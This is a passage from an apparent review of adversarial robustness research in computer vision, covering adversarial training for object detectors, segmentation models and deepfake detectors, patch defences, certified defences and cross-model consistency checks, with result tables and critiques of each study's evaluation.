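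An object detector's loss has two parts, one for class labels and one for box positions. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that attacking either part also harms the other, because both rely on the same backbone. But the two gradients often point in different directions. If a pixel's gradient is 0.3 for the labels and −0.4 for the positions, the sum is −0.1, and an attack step that follows the sum reduces the label loss. Zhang and Wang therefore compute two attacked versions of each training image, one per part, and train on whichever has the higher total loss.

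Li and colleagues retested this method with small attack steps. The table shows mAP for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC at 8/255. A "robust backbone" is one that has already had adversarial training on ImageNet.

| Training | Clean images | Attack on labels | Attack on positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Plain adversarial training | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
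| Plain adversarial training, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| Zhang and Wang's method, robust backbone | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 |

The choice of loss made little difference, but the robust backbone added 11 to 13 points under attack and recovered about half of the lost clean accuracy. Li and colleagues argue that the backbone helps because adversarial training needs a lot of data, and PASCAL VOC has only 16,551 training images, far fewer than ImageNet. Training for longer with an ordinary backbone did not close the gap.

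Later training can also erase the backbone's robustness. When Li and colleagues trained the backbone at the same learning rate as the rest of the object detector, using the optimiser from their final method, the detector scored 21.2 under the attack on labels, barely more than the 20.0 with an ordinary backbone. Cutting the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of that raised the score to 32.2.

Li and colleagues compared a two-stage detector, a one-stage detector and a relative of DETR on COCO, with a smaller attack budget of 4/255. Under the attack on labels, all three scored between 25 and 28 with a robust ResNet-50 backbone and about 32 with a robust ConvNeXt. The choice of backbone therefore mattered more than the choice of detector.

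Faster R-CNN's clean score still fell sharply with the ResNet-50 backbone, from 62.2 to 49.3, and attacks roughly halved what remained. Small objects fared worst. Under attack, all three detectors with this backbone scored only 5 to 7 on them, on the stricter scale that averages over IoU thresholds. That is a serious weakness if the small object is a distant pedestrian. The scores under attack are also upper limits, because Li and colleagues used 20-step PGD with three different losses, and a stronger attack could lower them. They judged AutoAttack too slow for object detectors, and some of its parts work only on classifiers.

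### Training patches and object detectors against each other

Adversarial training can also use patches. Bayer and colleagues computed a patch that hides people from YOLOv10, trained YOLOv10 to resist it, computed a new patch against the hardened model, and repeated the cycle. They call a patch from the first round first-order, one from the second round second-order, and so on. They trained each hardened model on images in which about a quarter of the people had patches on them.

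The training had almost no effect on accuracy on clean images, where average precision for people stayed at 0.58 to 0.59. Every hardened model resisted first-order patches better than the original YOLOv10 did, but higher-order patches did much more damage on average. When each round used three new patches and discarded the old ones, the models also lost some of their resistance to earlier patches. For example, a model trained on second-order patches resisted first-order patches less well than its predecessor had.

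Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set fixed the forgetting, and later models did better on average. None fully regained the accuracy they had with plain grey patches.

The hardened models may also help attackers. Bayer and colleagues tried the patches on 21 ordinary object detectors from the YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 families. Later patches tended to do more damage to these detectors when the training set had kept the earlier patches, though the trend was uneven. They tended to become weaker when the earlier patches had been dropped, apart from a clear gain in the second round. Each patch took about three and a half hours to compute, so the study covers only a few rounds and doesn't show whether attacks or defences would eventually prevail.

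### Adversarial training for segmentation models

Most defence research in segmentation concerns which attack to train on. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, name DDCAT as the earliest such method. It treats pixels with the properties of an object boundary differently from other pixels.

Song and colleagues' own attack, EroSeg, begins with pixels that the model classifies correctly but without much confidence, and then spreads to more confident ones. At step t, it targets correct pixels whose confidence is below:

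τₜ = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

The limit rises from 0.91 at the first step to 0.96 at the second and 0.98 at the third. The idea is that once the uncertain pixels change class, their neighbours lose the context that kept them stable. EroSeg also gives foreground pixels more than twice the weight of background pixels.

The table shows mIoU for DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC at 8/255. The number of steps in the first column refers to the attack used in training.

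| Training | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.8 | 33.0 | 21.1 |
| EroSeg, 3 steps | 73.5 | 34.6 | 21.6 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 65.8 | 38.0 | 25.1 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 67.9 | 36.9 | 24.6 |
| EroSeg, 7 steps | 71.5 | 39.9 | 26.6 |

EroSeg helps mainly on clean images, where models trained with it score almost 6 points higher than those trained with seven-step PGD. Under attack, the advantage is less than 2 points. All the hardened models lose another 11 to 13 points when the test attack increases from 10 steps to 20, and a longer attack would probably lower their scores further. Song and colleagues tested the trained models only with PGD and a Carlini-Wagner attack, not with the stronger attacks designed for segmentation.

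A robust backbone seems to help here too. Croce and colleagues' method, PIR-AT, starts adversarial training from one, and their UPerNet still scored 34.6 on the same dataset and budget under the much longer SEA attack. Li and colleagues tried their own method on panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and also separates individual objects. Their model scored 20.6 on the standard quality measure, compared with 15.9 for an earlier hardened model that faced a weaker attack.

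### Adversarial training for deepfake detectors

Deepfake detectors have to handle kinds of fake that were not in their training data, and adversarial training can make that harder. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five deepfake detectors on FaceForensics++ and tested them on that dataset and on Celeb-DF, which uses a different face-swapping method. They perturbed a fifth of the training images by up to 9/255 with PGD, with the one-step gradient-sign attack, or with FPBA, an attack on deepfake detectors that also changes an image's frequencies.

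The table gives the share of attacked images that the deepfake detectors misclassified, averaged over the three attacks.

| Adversarial training | FaceForensics++, surrogate of the same design | FaceForensics++, other surrogates | Celeb-DF, surrogate of the same design | Celeb-DF, other surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Gradient-sign attack | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
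| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, several surrogates | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Training on all three attacks almost eliminated errors on familiar data but increased them on Celeb-DF. Only training on FPBA lowered both Celeb-DF error rates, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to the traces that attacks leave on the training data. Training also gave little protection against unfamiliar attacks. Models trained on PGD and the gradient-sign attack still misclassified 35.7% of FPBA images from FaceForensics++.

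Performance on clean images hardly changed on FaceForensics++ and improved on Celeb-DF, where AUC rose from 79.8% to between 81.7% and 82.9%. The Celeb-DF rates in the table overstate the effect of the attacks because they include images that the models misclassify even without an attack.

The 1.1% figure needs even more caution because Serrano and colleagues computed the test attacks on the original models, before adversarial training, although they describe the test as white-box. The hardened models resisted these old attacks, but the test did not measure whether they would resist an attacker who computed new gradients on them.

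### Removing patches and proving limits

A patch covers only part of the picture, so a defence can try to remove it. Segment and Complete, a defence for object detectors, trains a segmentation network to mark patch pixels. An attacker may be able to make the network miss some of them, so a second step compares the marked area with squares of known sizes and blacks out every square that matches closely enough. This is guaranteed to cover a square patch of a known size if the network mislabels no more than a set number of pixels, but there is no proof that the network will be that accurate.

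A certified defence can prove that attacks within stated limits will fail. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for object detectors, draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image and makes masked copies, each with everything on one side of a line blacked out. Wherever a single patch lies, some of these masks cover it completely. If enough of the object remains visible in one of those copies, the detector can find it there, and ObjectSeeker keeps the bounding box. ObjectSeeker certifies an object after checking that this works for every possible patch position.

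The guarantee is only that some box will cover at least a chosen share of the object. The box may be inaccurate, and a patch can still create false objects.

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* describes a defence called demasked smoothing. It hides different parts of the image, fills them in with a model that reconstructs missing areas, segments each version and takes the majority label for each pixel. Suppose there are five versions and a patch can affect at most two. If all five agree on a pixel in the clean image, three votes stay the same whatever the patch contains, so the label can't change. If only four agree, the attacker can change two of those votes and therefore the label.

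On ADE20K, demasked smoothing certified an average of 46% of pixel labels against a patch covering 0.5% of the image. Against a 1% patch, it gave a weaker guarantee for 63% of pixels, that it would detect whether a patch had changed the label. Both patches are much smaller than the one Nesti and colleagues used in image files, which covered almost 9% of the image.

Randomised smoothing provides certificates against small changes to the whole image. The program adds random noise many times and takes each pixel's most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change it:

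R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, R is 0.17. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 512-by-512 colour image, alters each value by about a twentieth of one brightness level. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 size of about 28, so this certificate does not cover it. More noise gives a larger R but makes the picture harder to segment. The program estimates p from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Li and colleagues note that certified defences for object detectors also work only against "quite tiny perturbations".

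### Comparing two models in the same car

Instead of hardening a model, a car can compare its output with that of another model. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, pair an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object separately. Two outputs match if they have the same label and an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. The consistency score C combines the share of each model's objects that have a match, and simplifies to:

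C = 2 × matches / (objects found by the detector + objects found by the segmentation model)

If the object detector finds 10 objects, the other model finds 8, and 7 match, C is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects, of which only 4 match, C drops to 8/48, or 0.17, and the system raises an alarm.

Chen and colleagues tried to detect attacks by checking whether two models disagree about an image. They tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images, attacking one model in each pair with 40-step PGD at 16/255. The AUC for telling attacked images from clean ones was above 85% for every pair and reached 99.9% for the best. Pairs with similar architectures worked best, even though attacks transfer easily between them. The attack fools both models but makes them report different false objects, and similar models agree more often on clean images.

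They also designed an adaptive attack that tries to fool both models while making their candidate objects alike. The table shows its effect on one pair.

| Attack | Object detector, mAP | Segmentation model, mAP | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the object detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

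Even with the greatest weight on consistency, the check had an AUC of 0.95. This is better evidence than there is for most defences, but the clean scores in the table match a pair with two different backbones, not one of the similar pairs that Chen and colleagues recommend. The attack also only pushed the models' outputs towards agreement. An attacker could instead set the same target list of objects for both models, as in TOG.

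A whole-image score can also miss a small but dangerous change. Suppose both models normally find the same ten objects, and an attack hides one pedestrian from the object detector only. C is then 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. Checking each object separately would reveal the disagreement.

In a road test, Chen and colleagues printed an adversarial stop sign made with the ShapeShifter method and drove towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the object detector missed the sign but the segmentation model still found it, and the system logged an attack. The alert did not control the car. The paper does not report the number of runs or the false alarm rate. The sign was designed to fool only the object detector.

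Chen and colleagues also report that their consistency check detected 99.9% of attacks, compared with 19% for RobustDet, but the two figures measure different things. RobustDet succeeds only if it still finds the right objects, while the check only has to flag that something is wrong. The car then needs another way to find the pedestrian.

### Seven deepfake detectors retested

*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent retest of deepfake detectors. It tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 on faces from an attack study by Abdullah and colleagues (2024). The attack adjusts the weights of an image generator until surrogate models accept its faces as real, and adds no noise to the image. A text prompt keeps the content as requested, such as a smile. Six of the detectors had an accuracy of between 48.7% and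 66.0%, close to guessing. One of these six, FIRE, had scored 100% in its original tests. Only D³ held up, with an accuracy of 81.9%.

The attack may not explain all of these failures. D³ did no worse on the retest images than on ordinary faces from the same source, where it scored 80.8%, although its accuracy fell to 75.2% on the most effective set of attacked faces. The paper compares the other six detectors' results only with scores on different datasets, so some of their errors may come from an unfamiliar generator.

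Shahjahan and colleagues then tried to make the detectors more robust without training on attacked images. Their remedy has three parts:

- Shuffling and rotating pieces of the image, so that the model relies less on what the picture shows.
- Extracting the image's noise and analysing it separately.
- Measuring the kurtosis of the image's frequencies, along with simpler statistics.

Kurtosis shows how much of a set's variation comes from a few extreme values:

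kurtosis = E[(v − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here μ is the mean of the values v and σ is their standard deviation. If half the values are −1 and half are 1, the mean is 0 and the variance and kurtosis are both 1. If 98% are 0 and the rest are split evenly between −7.07 and 7.07, the mean and variance are the same, but the kurtosis is 50. Image generators can leave spikes at a few frequencies, and the team argues that the attack changes averages and variances but leaves these spikes in place.

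With all three parts, D³'s accuracy on the retest images rose from 81.9% to 97.15%. However, unlike the original, the new version had also trained on ordinary faces from the same source as the attacked ones. On RAID, whose images come from other generators and have added noise, average precision rose only from 0.857 to 0.873.

The role of kurtosis in D³ is also doubtful. The dimensions given in the paper suggest that the program computes each kurtosis from three numbers, one for each branch of the model. Any three numbers that are not all equal have a kurtosis of exactly 1.5, so the measure would carry no information.

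The results for five older deepfake detectors are more convincing, because the team trained the new versions on the same faces that Abdullah and colleagues had used. On fakes made with the strongest surrogate, the loss of recall shrank from 88.35 to 9.80 points for a frequency-based detector, but only from 72.76 to 58.60 points for one that examines small patches of the image.

The team also ran a preliminary adaptive test on the improved frequency-based detector. They optimised fakes to match the kurtosis of real photographs in each frequency band, and the detector's recall fell by about 30%.
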